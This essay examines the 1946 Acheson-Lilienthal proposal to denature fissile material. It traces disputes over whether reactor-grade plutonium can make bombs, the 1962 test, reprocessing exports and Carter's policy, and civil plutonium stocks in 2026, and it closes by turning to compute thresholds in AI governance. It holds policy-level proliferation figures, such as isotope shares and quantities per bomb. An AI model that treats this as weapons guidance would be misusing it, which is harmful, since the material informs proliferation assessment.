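The footnote is too simple on both counts. Diluted uranium can't be used in a bomb until somebody enriches it again, so "not technically possible" is wrong for one of the two materials. The board also never claimed that denatured material was permanently useless. In March it stated that a government could remove the denaturant, and it estimated how long it would take to turn a reactor's fuel into weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe are writing about politics and needed only a brief explanation, but they attribute to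 the board a stronger belief than the one it published.

The timing supports the second reading. The April statement came only 24 days after the date on the board's report, and anyone is unlikely to have made a new discovery about plutonium in that time. The twelve scientists almost certainly knew in March what they knew in April about weaker weapons. That includes Oppenheimer and Thomas, although Thomas was a chemist and may have relied on the physicists.

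But the lecture notes claim more than their evidence supports. Their only source for the claim that the scientists demanded the press release is the release itself, in which the State Department says that Groves convened the group after questions arose in public. Groves had already complained that the board played down inspection, so he had his own reason to want expectations of denaturing lowered. The statement the scientists signed also defended the board, saying that it had never claimed what its critics supposed, and they still expected denaturing to be useful.

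Herken's evidence that opinion on denaturing shifted needs similar care. He calls denaturing perhaps the weakest element of the plan and says that Oppenheimer later acknowledged this. Oppenheimer had originally argued that any attempt to reconvert the material would alert the Authority in time for it to respond. Herken quotes an undated paper by Oppenheimer and other scientists on the folly of counting on a year's warning. But nearly the same words appear in the published statement, after the condition about separation plants. With that condition, the passage means that denaturing can't be trusted where somebody may have a secret plant, not that the one-to-three-year estimate was wrong.

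The evidence best fits a belief between the two readings. The scientists seem to have thought that denaturing would either delay a cheating government or deprive its weapons of most of their power, and that this was worth having. They knew that it would not make every material useless. Some of their caveats did not reach the public, as when "do not readily lend themselves" became "harmless". But the press cannot have dropped the most important one in March, that some denatured material could still make a weaker bomb, because the board had not stated it and had at most implied it with the word "effective". By the time the scientists said it plainly, the idea of a safe atomic fuel was already circulating.

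In the 1972 study for Congress, Wu judged that the American position on denaturing had rested on a technology forecast, a principle that after 25 years "remained undemonstrated in practice". She called it a case in which scientific advisers' forecasts would not have met the diplomats' needs.

The word "forecast" describes the board's doubts about more ingenious weapons, but not its claim about methods that already existed. "Undemonstrated" obscures the difference between uranium and plutonium. By 1972 American officials had relied on diluted uranium for years, while Carson Mark had publicly warned against trusting the same idea for plutonium.

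Wu was right about what the diplomats needed. A delegate drafting the list of safe activities had to know whether a nation could safely run a power reactor on plutonium, on uranium, on both or on neither. The scientists had told the public that denaturing worked differently in different materials and would probably help, but the delegate needed a separate answer for each material to write a rule.

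## How the idea affected nuclear trade and the dispute over reactor plutonium

Nobody had to write that rule, because the United Nations talks ended without creating an Authority. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States wanted to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The 1946 board had wanted an international owner in charge of the dangerous plants before any nation received a power reactor. Under Atoms for Peace, governments and companies exported reactors, fuel and knowledge without any such owner in place. From 1957 the IAEA inspected some of the buyers' nuclear activities.

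### Why exporters were so relaxed

The United States declassified a lot of data on PUREX, a chemical process for extracting plutonium from used fuel. According to Jones, the Chinese later said that the release had significantly helped their weapons programme. India quickly built a reprocessing plant with help from an American company and had made plutonium metal by 1965. The board had classed such plants as dangerous whatever fuel went into them.

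Some critics of nuclear power say the idea of denaturing led exporters to assume that plutonium from power reactors was unfit for bombs, or could be made so. Jones has a simpler explanation for the exports, that the 1950s and 1960s were "a very lax time for nonproliferation".

The exports of those years fit Jones's explanation better. The United States also shipped highly enriched uranium to many countries, and nobody could have thought that this material was denatured. PUREX works just as well on fuel removed early to get weapons-grade plutonium, so even a firm believer in denaturing had a reason to keep the data secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, does not distinguish between grades of plutonium. If the negotiators had relied on that distinction, they would probably have written it in, though they may have left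 it out to keep the text simple.

American controls on reprocessing also remained lax after the government learned that reactor plutonium could explode. In the mid-1970s, the Energy Research and Development Administration ran the weapons programme and decided whether foreign customers could send American-supplied fuel to another country for reprocessing. It held the results of the 1962 test, so at least some of its staff knew this about reactor plutonium. According to *At the Crossroads of the Plutonium Economy*, a legal article written while Congress was still debating new export rules, the agency approved these transfers with too little regard for the risk of proliferation. Several environmental groups petitioned it in the spring of 1977 to adopt proper rules.

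Exporters and buyers also had a positive reason to want reprocessing. In the early 1950s geologists knew of very little uranium worth mining, and ordinary reactors get most of their energy from uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Engineers hoped to solve this with the breeder reactor, which runs on plutonium and turns more uranium-238 into plutonium than it consumes. Using all the uranium instead of 0.7% would multiply the energy by 1/0.007, or about 140, though Jones puts the practical gain at roughly a hundredfold. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have almost 2,000 gigawatts of breeders by about now, more than the country's total generating capacity today. For anyone who believed such forecasts, refusing to export reprocessing plants meant denying other countries a future energy supply.

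The belief in denaturing probably mattered more in the 1970s, when exporters had to answer objections.

### The sales to Japan, Pakistan and Brazil

Japan bought a reprocessing plant from France in 1971. France agreed to sell one to Pakistan in 1974, and West Germany included one in a nuclear deal with Brazil in 1975. India's test of a nuclear device in May 1974 made all such plants look more dangerous. Jones says it is now known that Pakistan's purchase was part of its weapons programme.

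The West Germans defended the Brazilian deal by arguing that weapons-grade plutonium could contain no more than 2% plutonium-240. Plutonium from a power reactor contains far more, so on this view Brazil would get fuel and not bomb material. The figure was accurate for American weapons from 1945 to 1949 but had been out of date since then. American officials did not correct it publicly, presumably because the information was still secret.

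The defence would have been weak even if the figure had been right. A reprocessing plant can handle fuel from any reactor of a suitable type, and the country that owns the reactor decides when to take the fuel out. At most, denaturing could have made one kind of used fuel safe, so selling the plant would still have been unsafe.

The disclosures of November 1976 and July 1977 removed this defence. Jones writes that they "helped to increase pressure" on France and West Germany, and neither sale was completed. This claim is plausible, but the disclosures were only one influence, since the Indian test had already alarmed the governments concerned. The disclosures came too late to affect the sale to Japan, whose plant started operating in 1981.

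### Carter's change of policy

Jones makes a larger claim about American policy. He says that the work of Pan Heuristics, his research group, led to the major change under President Carter. The dates make this hard to accept in full:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1976 | Pan Heuristics finds the memoranda |
| 25 September 1976 | Carter, then a candidate, promises to stop the Barnwell reprocessing plant |
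| 28 October 1976 | President Ford puts Barnwell on hold |
| Mid-November 1976 | Government scientists brief others on reactor-grade plutonium |
| 7 April 1977 | Carter defers commercial reprocessing indefinitely |
| July 1977 | The government discloses the 1962 test |

Barnwell was a full-sized commercial plant under construction in South Carolina. In his September speech, according to the American broadcaster PBS, Carter said he would allow it to run only if it was needed, safe and under multinational control. Ford had ordered a secret study, and he announced the hold five days before the election. The basic worry, according to an account on PBS's website, was separated plutonium, the key ingredient of a bomb. Both candidates had therefore turned against rapid reprocessing before the November briefings, though officials may have seen the Pan Heuristics findings earlier, and some already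 had the secret data.

Carter also had political reasons for opposing reprocessing. According to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2002), he announced his opposition early in the campaign to win credibility with environmentalists. The position let him promise them action on proliferation while assuring the industry that he was not against nuclear power.

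In April 1977 Carter cited the dangers of proliferation and "strong scientific and economic evidence", and said that nuclear power could be viable and economic without reprocessing. The reprocessing plant at Barnwell would get no federal money. Unlike the economic argument, the proliferation argument depended on the plutonium's isotopes, because there would be much less reason to fear the plutonium in power reactor fuel if it could not explode. So the disclosures probably did more to justify the policy than to cause it. They mattered most in justifying it to foreign governments, which Carter was asking to give up plans they had held for twenty years.

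In the late 1970s, ministers in several countries with advanced nuclear industries continued to say that power reactor plutonium was unsuitable for bombs, and some of their advisers thought American statements to the contrary were exaggerated or political. Their suspicion was understandable, because the United States was asking its commercial rivals to cancel sales based on evidence it would not show them. But the United States was also stopping its own plant at Barnwell, which is hard to explain as a commercial manoeuvre.

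### Would a government use it?

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that reactor-grade plutonium is harder to work with, and Jones himself writes that a country with a choice would always take weapons-grade plutonium. He grants that nobody has tested plutonium with as much plutonium-240 as modern power reactors produce. Most of the sceptics concede that some kind of nuclear explosion is possible.

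But they deny that it matters. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, argued in 2002 that the material is so difficult to use that no country would ever choose it. In 1993, Tokio Kanoh, a director of Tokyo Electric Power, had compared the effort to "building a plane with iron".

This argument has some merit, because a government that spends years and a great deal of money on a weapon wants to know what it will do, and the chain reaction in reactor-grade plutonium is very likely to start early. The five established nuclear powers all chose weapons-grade plutonium. A government that controls a reactor can also make weapons-grade plutonium by removing fuel early, so it may never need reactor-grade plutonium. Pellaud concluded that the IAEA should relax its safeguards on plutonium with a high share of plutonium-240, which would let inspectors spend more time on other dangers.

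Jones answers that the five powers chose weapons-grade plutonium because it was easier for them to get at the time. For a country that already has tonnes of separated reactor-grade plutonium, making weapons-grade material would take a long time and might expose its plans, so its real choice could be between reactor-grade plutonium and no bomb. He adds that Sweden and Pakistan both based their weapons programmes on reactor-grade plutonium at one time, and that India may be using some today. The Indian case is a guess, and neither Sweden nor Pakistan ended up building such weapons. The Swedish and Pakistani programmes still count against Pellaud's "ever", because planners in both countries judged the material adequate.

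Pellaud's proposal could also defeat itself, as Jones points out. If governments relaxed the controls on this plutonium because they thought nobody would want it, it would become the easiest bomb material to get, and more countries would have a reason to want it.

The IAEA has not relaxed its safeguards. Olli Heinonen, who used to run them, writes in the foreword to Jones's book that people have suggested treating the two grades separately, but that the agency's staff consulted the nuclear-weapon states and decided this would not be prudent. People still disagree publicly about how reliable such weapons could be, and probably will while the relevant calculations are secret.

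Politicians have been less careful than the experts. In 1993 Lady Chalker, a British minister, told the House of Lords that reactor-grade plutonium was "not suitable" for nuclear weapons. Ten days later the Foreign Office withdrew the statement and said she had been "improvising". Jones also criticises President Obama for describing weapons-grade plutonium in 2015 as a raw material "necessary for a nuclear bomb". Obama was defending an agreement that stopped Iran's Arak reactor from making weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation but let it make an intermediate grade, which even the nuclear industry accepts is usable in weapons. He may only have been simplifying, but a listener would have been left with the 1946 idea that other grades of plutonium are unsuitable for bombs.

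### What exploded in 1962

Several sceptics doubt that the plutonium in the American test was reactor-grade by the present definition. Until the 1970s American officials called any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240 "reactor-grade". They then renamed material from 7% to just under 19% "fuel-grade" and kept "reactor-grade" for plutonium at 19% or more. When the Department of Energy released details of the test, it explained this change but did not say which definition it was using.

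The omission gave the sceptics a fair opening. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi wrote in 1996 of "government deception" and cited British sources for the view that the plutonium was fuel-grade. Others have offered figures, which Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used*, collected and disputed:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium-240 | Present American name |
|---|---|---|
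| Pellaud, 2002 | 12% | Fuel-grade |
| World Nuclear Association | About 13–14% | Fuel-grade |
| Australian safeguards office, 2006 | 14–18% | Fuel-grade |
| Jones, 2013 | 20–23% | Reactor-grade |

Pellaud's figure comes from a private communication with someone he did not name. The sceptics' best evidence is about the reactors in Britain, which supplied the plutonium. In the years before the test, Britain's eight military reactors, at Calder Hall and Chapelcross, were mostly making weapons-grade material with 8% plutonium-240 or less. The first two British civil power reactors started up only in the summer of 1962 and would have needed about a year to produce plutonium above that level. So it is not obvious where Britain could have found reactor-grade plutonium.

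Jones looked for it in the records of both countries. In October 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Hanford for 11 kilograms of plutonium with 20% plutonium-240. The fuel kept rupturing in the reactor, and Hanford gave up after nearly two years, having made about 10 kilograms at 15%. The Americans then turned to Britain, where engineers had been testing fuel for the new civil reactors by leaving it in the military ones for much longer than usual. From published figures on that fuel, Jones calculates that kilograms of plutonium with 20 to 23% plutonium-240 would have been available by the middle of 1962. He also cites Carson Mark of Los Alamos, who said in 1993 that the test used the highest plutonium-240 content available.

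Jones's case against the low figures is strong. The United States already had plutonium at 15%, so it had little reason to ask an ally for material at 12%. (It might have wanted a larger quantity, but Mark's remark would still count against Pellaud's figure.) Jones's own range is less secure, because it depends on the date of the test and on a remark that Mark made three decades after the event. Jones counts 36 American tests in 1962 that match the official description, dated from January to December. If the right one took place in the first months of the year, the British fuel would have spent less time in the reactor and its plutonium would have contained less plutonium-240. It seems safer to say that the level was probably above 15%, and quite possibly above 19%, than that it was "very likely" 20 to 23%.

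This uncertainty matters little, because the Department of Energy used the test mainly to check its predictions, and Jones notes that plutonium at 15% would also have worked for that. The sceptics are right that the announcement was unclear, but that doesn't show the conclusion was wrong.

### Heat as a denaturant

A newer proposal relies on plutonium-238. In 1980 an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology* suggested raising this isotope's share of reactor plutonium by adding neptunium to the fuel. Plutonium-238 decays fast enough to give off about 570 watts of heat per kilogram, roughly 300 times as much as plutonium-239. It usually makes up 1 or 2% of power reactor plutonium. At 2%, it adds about 11 watts to each kilogram of plutonium, and at 15% it would add about 86.

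Using heat from plutonium-238 to denature plutonium is in principle a better idea than the board's. Enough heat could stop anyone from building a working weapon, so the minimum-yield argument doesn't apply. Günter Kessler, a retired scientist from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, published a book in 2011 that sets plutonium-238 limits above which he considers plutonium "proliferation proof". He argues that plutonium from the most common type of power reactor already contains enough plutonium-238.

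The IAEA accepts the principle in an extreme case: its standard safeguards agreement allows an exemption for plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238. That material is used as a heat source in applications such as spacecraft, and no power station produces anything like it. The dispute is about much smaller shares of plutonium-238, where Mark and the National Academy of Sciences committee disagree with Kessler. Mark thought the heat of ordinary reactor-grade plutonium was an easy problem to solve. Jones objects that Kessler's limits do not apply to weapons in general because he analysed only weapons like the Nagasaki bomb. The board made the same mistake when it took "methods we now know" as its standard.

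The neptunium scheme has drawbacks. Neptunium can itself be used in weapons, which the scheme's proponents did not realise in 1980. Hotter plutonium would also make the fuel harder to make and handle, and half of the plutonium-238 decays in about 88 years. Nobody has put any such scheme into practice.

### Who wanted which answer

Companies and laboratories that had planned on plutonium fuel needed reactor plutonium to be harmless, or at least unattractive for weapons. A lecturer on a reprocessing course in Norway in 1967 admitted that Canadian arguments against reprocessing had been "a bit worrying" for people in the field and wondered whether they should look for new jobs, but concluded that they need not worry. Jones quotes him to show a conflict of interest. The example is fair, but Jones is an opponent who has worked on the subject for most of his career, and his reputation is tied to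 the opposite view. Pan Heuristics wanted to ban reprocessing plants and plutonium fuel from countries without nuclear weapons, a recommendation that depended on reactor plutonium being dangerous.

These interests explain why the argument has lasted, but they don't show which side is right. Statements that people made against their own interest are better evidence. The American government made one when it admitted that a material its own industry wanted to sell could be used to make bombs.

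Economics has done more than physics to limit the use of plutonium fuel. Prospectors found plenty of uranium once there were buyers for it, and breeder reactors proved harder to build than expected. Some countries turned to mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium for ordinary reactors, but Jones says it costs more than uranium fuel even if the plutonium is free. As a result, plutonium accumulated. In 1993 an industry group predicted that the world's civil stock would peak at 120 tonnes in 1997 and fall to 10 tonnes by 2003, but it had reached 270 tonnes by the end of 2014.

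Spurgeon Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, writes that this history "dramatically demonstrated the wisdom" of Carter's decision. Keeny had been a senior arms control official under Carter, so he was judging his own side's policy. He seems to be right about the economics. It is harder to know whether the policy restrained other countries, because several kept reprocessing.

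### Civil plutonium in 2026

Governments declared about 379 tonnes of civil plutonium at the end of 2024, 5 tonnes more than a year earlier, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. That is enough for about 47,000 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first bomb. Only about 146 tonnes are under international safeguards, and the rest is covered by promises not to use it for military purposes. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world's total stock of separated plutonium, civil and military, was about 570 tonnes at the start of 2025.

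Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of the civil stock, more than any other country without nuclear weapons, but kept only 8.6 tonnes at home. Most of the rest is in Britain and France, which reprocessed the fuel. Japan recovered no additional plutonium from used fuel in 2025, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Japan's large plant at Rokkasho is meant to separate 8 tonnes a year, but its completion has been repeatedly postponed, according to *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (nuclear-news, 2026). *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the Japanese government still insists on recycling, although a reactor designed to reuse the plutonium has failed. Yamaguchi writes that Britain, Germany and the United States gave up reprocessing largely because of cost and technical problems.

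The United States is now reconsidering. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base*, which made recycling and reprocessing nuclear fuel a federal policy aim. He also halted most of a programme that was diluting surplus plutonium and burying it in New Mexico. (This dilution mixes plutonium with substances that chemists could separate out again, so it is not denaturing.) The Department of Energy (2026) announced in June that it had begun negotiations on 27 May with five companies, including Oklo and Standard Nuclear, over using nearly 20 tonnes of the surplus in advanced reactor fuel or research. The companies would pay for their own processing plants, and the department promises binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight.

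*Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reported that experts called the plan risky within a day of the talks starting. Then, on 8 September, three campaign groups demanded a public environmental review, as the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (2026) reported in *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*. The groups put the amount at 19.7 tonnes and describe it as weapons-grade. If it is, the old argument about plutonium-240 does not apply, because the companies would hold the kind of plutonium that bomb designers prefer. Its safety would depend entirely on guards, accounting and inspection, which the 1946 board had thought too weak to rely on.

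## The report's other technical assumptions and its provision for revising them

Besides denaturing, the 1946 plan depended on the board's assumptions that nobody could release atomic energy without uranium, that rich uranium ore occurred in few places, and that no country could hide a whole bomb programme. The assumption about uranium has held for eighty years, the one about ore held for about ten, and the one about secrecy has a mixed record. The board expected to be wrong about something and wanted the Atomic Development Authority to find the errors, but it said much less about what the Authority could do after finding one.

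### No atomic energy without uranium

In its chapter on the state of scientific knowledge, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that physicists already had "firm anchor points" on which to build a control system. Some people in 1946 thought the science was changing too fast to support any policy. The board cited a remark, attributed to a high official, that atomic energy would soon come from common materials such as clay, which would have made it pointless to control mines.

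The report's other main assumption was that atomic energy would depend on uranium. Only the lightest and heaviest nuclei release energy on a large scale. Heavy nuclei release it by splitting, and uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Light nuclei release it by fusing, as in the sun, at temperatures of many millions of degrees. The board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that maintaining such reactions on Earth would not be possible "for the foreseeable future".

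The board had wanted assumptions that would last "the next decade or two", but the United States set off a large fusion explosion in November 1952. The report's sentence about fusion was not strictly wrong, because it referred to maintaining fusion, which is harder than setting it off for an instant. But Oppenheimer knew that Los Alamos had been studying a hydrogen bomb since the war, and a reader of the report would not have guessed it. The hydrogen bomb did little to weaken the plan itself, because it needs a fission explosion to set it off and therefore needs material that comes from uranium. Scientists have since identified other materials that can be used in weapons, such as neptunium, but reactors make these from uranium too.

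### Scarce ore and the case for plutonium fuel

The board did not think uranium was rare, and it expected many new sources to be found. But it understood from the experts that high concentrations occurred "only under very special geologic conditions", so the Authority would have a fairly limited area to survey and control.

The best figures on uranium supply were secret. During the war Groves had started an intelligence project, code-named Murray Hill, whose staff reviewed tens of thousands of documents about uranium deposits, according to the Nuclear Museum. He summarised the findings on 3 December 1945 in a letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. The United States, Britain and their partners controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. The large deposits that could be developed soon, in South Africa and Sweden, were of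 lower grade. Groves thought Russian ore was far inferior and probably out of reach unless the Russians completely disregarded the cost. He also wrote that complete control of the world's supply was impossible, and called all his figures rough approximations.

These figures mostly reflected how little anyone had searched for uranium, which had few commercial uses before the war. Wu reports in her study for the U.S. Congress that Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's delegation, doubted that the Authority could manage all the sources. In July 1947 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission was still surveying known ores and looking for new ones. During the 1950s, with the government now eager to buy, prospectors found large deposits in the American West and in Canada. The Soviet Union did disregard the cost, and it got much of its early ore from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, neither of which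 appears in Groves's letter.

Scarcity would have been a weak protection against bombs in any case, because a bomb programme needs little ore. Groves took 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the smallest practicable working stock, while world production of uranium in 1939 was about 1,000 tons. A power industry needs far more. The UN commission's technical committee worked through an example in its report, printed by the United Nations (1946). A thousand tons of natural uranium contains about 7,000 kilograms of uranium-235, or 19 kilograms for each day of the year. Burning one kilogram a day gives about 100,000 kilowatts of electricity at 10% efficiency, so the world's whole yearly output would supply

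19 × 100,000 ≈ 1.9 million kilowatts,

about as much as two large modern reactors. If reactors could also use the uranium-238, and thorium as well, the committee put the figure at several hundred million kilowatts.

Anyone who believed that ore was scarce therefore had to plan on turning uranium-238 into plutonium. Walter Zinn, one of the twelve scientists who signed the April statement on denaturing, proposed a reactor that would make both electricity and plutonium. Uranium-238 would surround the fuel and catch spare neutrons. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Leads to Idaho* recounts that Groves approved the proposal in 1946 because the shortage seemed serious.

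The mistake about ore made the mistake about plutonium more serious. If the board had expected uranium to be plentiful, it could have offered nations power reactors that ran on diluted uranium and dropped its claim about plutonium fuel. Problems would have remained, since such reactors make plutonium as they run and enrichment was expensive in 1946. The board also had another reason to want plutonium fuel, because the Authority's own reactors would be producing it. The board was more optimistic about supply than Groves and saw "no significant limitations" on atomic power at the scale of the world's energy use, but it can hardly have expected to reach that scale on uranium-235 alone.

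Plentiful ore was bad for the plan in another way, because it meant more places where someone might open an illegal mine.

### Whether a country could hide the whole effort

The American project was the evidence for the board's third assumption, that a programme from mine to bomb was too big to hide. The technical committee's report lists $1.95 billion in funds up to June 1945, 125,000 construction workers at the peak and 65,000 operating staff on the day Hiroshima was bombed. The gaseous diffusion plant alone had cost $545 million.

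The same figures could support the opposite conclusion, since the United States kept all this from the public until it used the bomb. It had wartime censorship, and it did not keep the secret from Soviet spies, so the American case suggests that a large programme can escape general notice but perhaps not a determined search. The board seems to have been unsure whether such an effort could be hidden. In its chapter on the Authority's functions, it states that the effort "should be impossible to hide", but in its chapter on scientific knowledge it warns that even a vast effort might be concealed. The statements are compatible if the first assumes that the Authority is at work, with its geologists and its right to visit, and the second does not. In that case, secrecy is hard only if the Authority is good at its job.

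The technical committee added that a country might break up its large plants into smaller units, and that somebody might invent a cheaper way to enrich uranium. The gas centrifuge later made both smaller plants and cheaper enrichment possible.

The evidence from later programmes is mixed. Wu describes how the Soviet government imposed a blackout on its nuclear research from 1944 and closed the country to almost all foreigners. American officials badly misjudged Soviet progress before the 1949 test, but this does not test the board's system, because nobody had a right to inspect Soviet sites. Iraq is a closer test. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme there, although the IAEA had been regularly checking the country's declared sites. Part of the programme used the electromagnetic method of wartime Oak Ridge. Iraq had not yet made a bomb when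 the programme was discovered, but the discovery came only because of the war.

The board's argument also applies only to a country that starts by mining its own ore. Wu notes that the board gave little thought to a black market in fissile material, and a government that buys its material, or takes it from a power station, skips most of the production chain. Denaturing was supposed to force such a government to build a separation plant, so much of the assurance about secrecy depends on denaturing working.

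| Assumption | Main basis in 1946 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy requires uranium | Well-tested physics | Still true for weapons and power stations |
| Rich ore occurs in few places | Surveys of a metal that few people had looked for | Wrong within about ten years |
| Nobody can hide a programme from mine to bomb | The size of the American project | Mixed, and weaker as plants shrank |
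| Uranium can be denatured | Well-tested physics | True, but enrichment reverses it |
| Plutonium can be denatured | The effect of stray neutrons on weapons | False |

The claims that rested on physics alone held up best. The others depended on how hard people had searched or how well engineers could build something, and both changed quickly. The claim that plutonium could be denatured depended partly on weapon design, though it appeared to rest on physics alone.

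### How the Authority was to find its mistakes

At the end of its chapter on safe and dangerous activities, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that the line between them "will not stay fixed". The board added that no control agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to re-examine the line, and the board made re-examination a permanent duty of the Authority. The introduction to the report's detailed plan allows for the line to move "in either direction".

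The Authority would research atomic explosives mainly to learn where to draw the line between safe and dangerous activities, and the board wanted it to be the first to know if a new material became dangerous. The UN technical committee agreed that the people in charge of safeguards could best adapt them by taking part in new developments.

In principle, this would have caught the plutonium error quickly. The Authority's weapons staff would have had to ask how small an explosion denatured plutonium could give, and the American files already held the figure of about a kiloton. But the staff might not have seen those files in time. The United States was to hand over its secrets in stages, and Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that information on building the bomb would not be essential "until the last stage". The report's chapter on the transition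 also allows for a charter that postpones explosives research to a late date. Yet the same chapter calls for the Authority to permit small reactors with denatured fuel in its earliest days, and the board expected power reactors to follow within some years. The Authority could therefore have been licensing reactors that relied on denaturing before it could check whether denaturing worked.

A charter could have fixed this by requiring the Authority to do its weapons research before the first power licence was issued. The United States would then have had to give up its most closely guarded secrets earlier, which Congress would have resisted. The Soviet Union might have objected too, since the Authority's right to do weapons research at all was still in dispute at the UN in 1947.

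The Authority would also have had a conflict of interest. It was supposed to promote atomic power as well as police it, and by the time it tested denatured plutonium, it would already have been producing the material and leasing it out. The board thought that combining the two jobs would keep the staff well informed. It probably would have, but it might also have made them slow to announce that their main product could be used in bombs.

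### Who could take a permission back

The board listed difficulties that it did not solve, including how to withdraw "safe activities, assigned to national hands" after a discovery showed them to be dangerous. In its chapter on organisation, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* does suggest who might have to approve a change in the line between safe and dangerous activities. Some questions would go to the individual nations, some to a UN organ such as the Security Council, and some to the Authority's own administrators.

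Each choice has a problem in this case. If the nations must approve, a government can block the loss of its own power stations. If the Security Council decides, its permanent members could do the same with a veto. The Authority's administrators could act fastest, but few governments would sign a treaty that let foreign officials shut down part of their electricity supply on the basis of secret weapons research.

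Baruch's delegation proposed a partial answer in July 1946, in a memorandum that the United Nations printed with the Commission's report. Under its proposal, other UN bodies should accept the Authority's decisions unless those decisions were clearly mistaken or outside the Authority's powers. A review board might hear appeals on matters that did not threaten peace, and the Security Council would then enforce the result as a procedural question, on which no veto applies. Seizing property that the Authority owned or licensed would be a serious offence, and no veto could stop enforcement. A government that refused to return leased fuel might well have fallen under this rule. But the memorandum does not mention changes in what counts as dangerous, and the Soviet Union rejected any such limit on the veto.

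### A recall of denatured plutonium

Suppose the governments had agreed anyway. The treaty takes effect in 1948, the Authority starts licensing national power stations in 1955, and in 1960 its weapons laboratory reports that a bomb made from denatured plutonium can destroy much of a city.

By the technical committee's figures, a reactor producing 500,000 kilowatts of heat burns about half a kilogram of fissile material a day. A station that keeps half a year's supply in the reactor and in storage would have about 90 kilograms, and a country with five such stations would have about 450. The IAEA now assumes that a first bomb takes 8 kilograms, so the country would have enough for more than fifty bombs.

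The Authority owns this plutonium, but the host country physically holds it. The board admitted that the Authority could not defend even its own plants against the host country, and that a UN guard would be "little more than a token". A recall therefore needs the host government's cooperation at every step. Its engineers have to shut down the reactors and unload the radioactive fuel, and the government has to let the fuel leave the country.

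The Authority must also decide whether to explain the recall. An explanation would reveal to every government with a power station that it already holds bomb material, but governments will refuse to close stations they have paid for if they are given no reason. Secrecy would probably fail anyway in an organisation with staff from many nations.

The countries with the most fuel might be the least willing to return it. Under the competitive bidding that the board had suggested, safe power stations would tend to go to countries short of other energy. The board planned a strategic balance only for the dangerous plants, so once the fuel from the safe ones turns out to be usable in weapons, that balance depends partly on which countries needed electricity. Each government also has a reason to wait until its rivals have returned their fuel.

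Warning time falls sharply at once, before anyone has broken a rule. The board's two or three years of warning depended largely on a government needing a separation plant, and it no longer does. It only needs to clean the used fuel and make the weapons, and stored unused fuel doesn't even need cleaning. A government with a hidden weapons works ready might need months or less. Taking the fuel would still be a clear violation, but other countries would have little time to respond.

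The Authority's one strong means of pressure is to stop deliveries of the fuel it makes. That would force a government that wants electricity to bargain within half a year, but one that wants bombs could switch off its reactors and keep the fuel it has. The Authority could also offer diluted uranium in exchange, or buy the power stations and run them itself. Either would take years, and in the meantime the fuel would be under the kind of inspection that the board had called inadequate.

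### Starting strict

The alternative was for the Authority to keep all large reactors at first and license national ones only after the weapons laboratory had tested the claim about denaturing. This would have caused little delay, because the board expected no national power reactors for several years anyway. Governments would also have agreed much more readily to receive power stations later than to give up ones they already had. Excessive leniency would have been the more dangerous error, because it would have left countries with material for bombs, whereas excessive strictness would have left them buying electricity from an owner they resented.

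The board, however, reasonably feared that a complete monopoly would lose the plan so much support that governments might never adopt it. A strict start could also become permanent, because the Authority would decide when to give up its own power, and other countries would find it hard to check any excuse for delay that relied on weapons research. A charter might have reduced this danger by setting a date for the test and requiring the Authority to publish its conclusion.

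The board also seems to have thought that tightening the rules later would be fairly easy. It wrote that if other raw materials ever became dangerous, adding them to a working system would be "far easier" than setting up the system. This is reasonable for a material that nobody uses yet, but not for fuel already running power stations.

One compromise would have been to lease plutonium for a few years at a time, with each lease ending unless the Authority renewed it. Nobody would have had to vote to withdraw anything, and a government that kept the fuel after its lease ended would plainly have been in breach. Small deliveries would have limited how much it could keep. The board's plan already included leasing and small stocks of bomb material, so this would have been a modest change, but it would not have helped against a government willing to break the treaty.

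The United States later tried to recall the weapons-grade uranium it had exported for research reactors. In 1978 it began a programme to convert those reactors to fuel below 20% enrichment, and it has since taken back much of the original material. Almost fifty years later, the conversion of research reactors is still unfinished, even though most of the governments were friendly, the United States could offer replacement fuel, and few cities depended on the reactors for electricity.

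## AI governance and the computing-power threshold

AI governance researchers have mostly studied the politics of the 1946 plan, asking why a government with a monopoly on the bomb offered to give it up and why the offer failed. Few have asked whether the plan's technical basis was sound. That question matters more now because several AI laws also rely on a technical measure, the amount of computing used to train a model, to separate dangerous work from ordinary work.

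### What writers on AI take from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the early atomic years. In the right circumstances, a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy, and it may even win over people who judge policy by national power. But secrecy and domestic politics hinder such proposals, and officials muddle through with poor information. Scientists can strongly influence the policy, though their opponents may call them politically naive. None of the lessons deals with scientists who get the technical facts wrong, and denaturing appears in a footnote.

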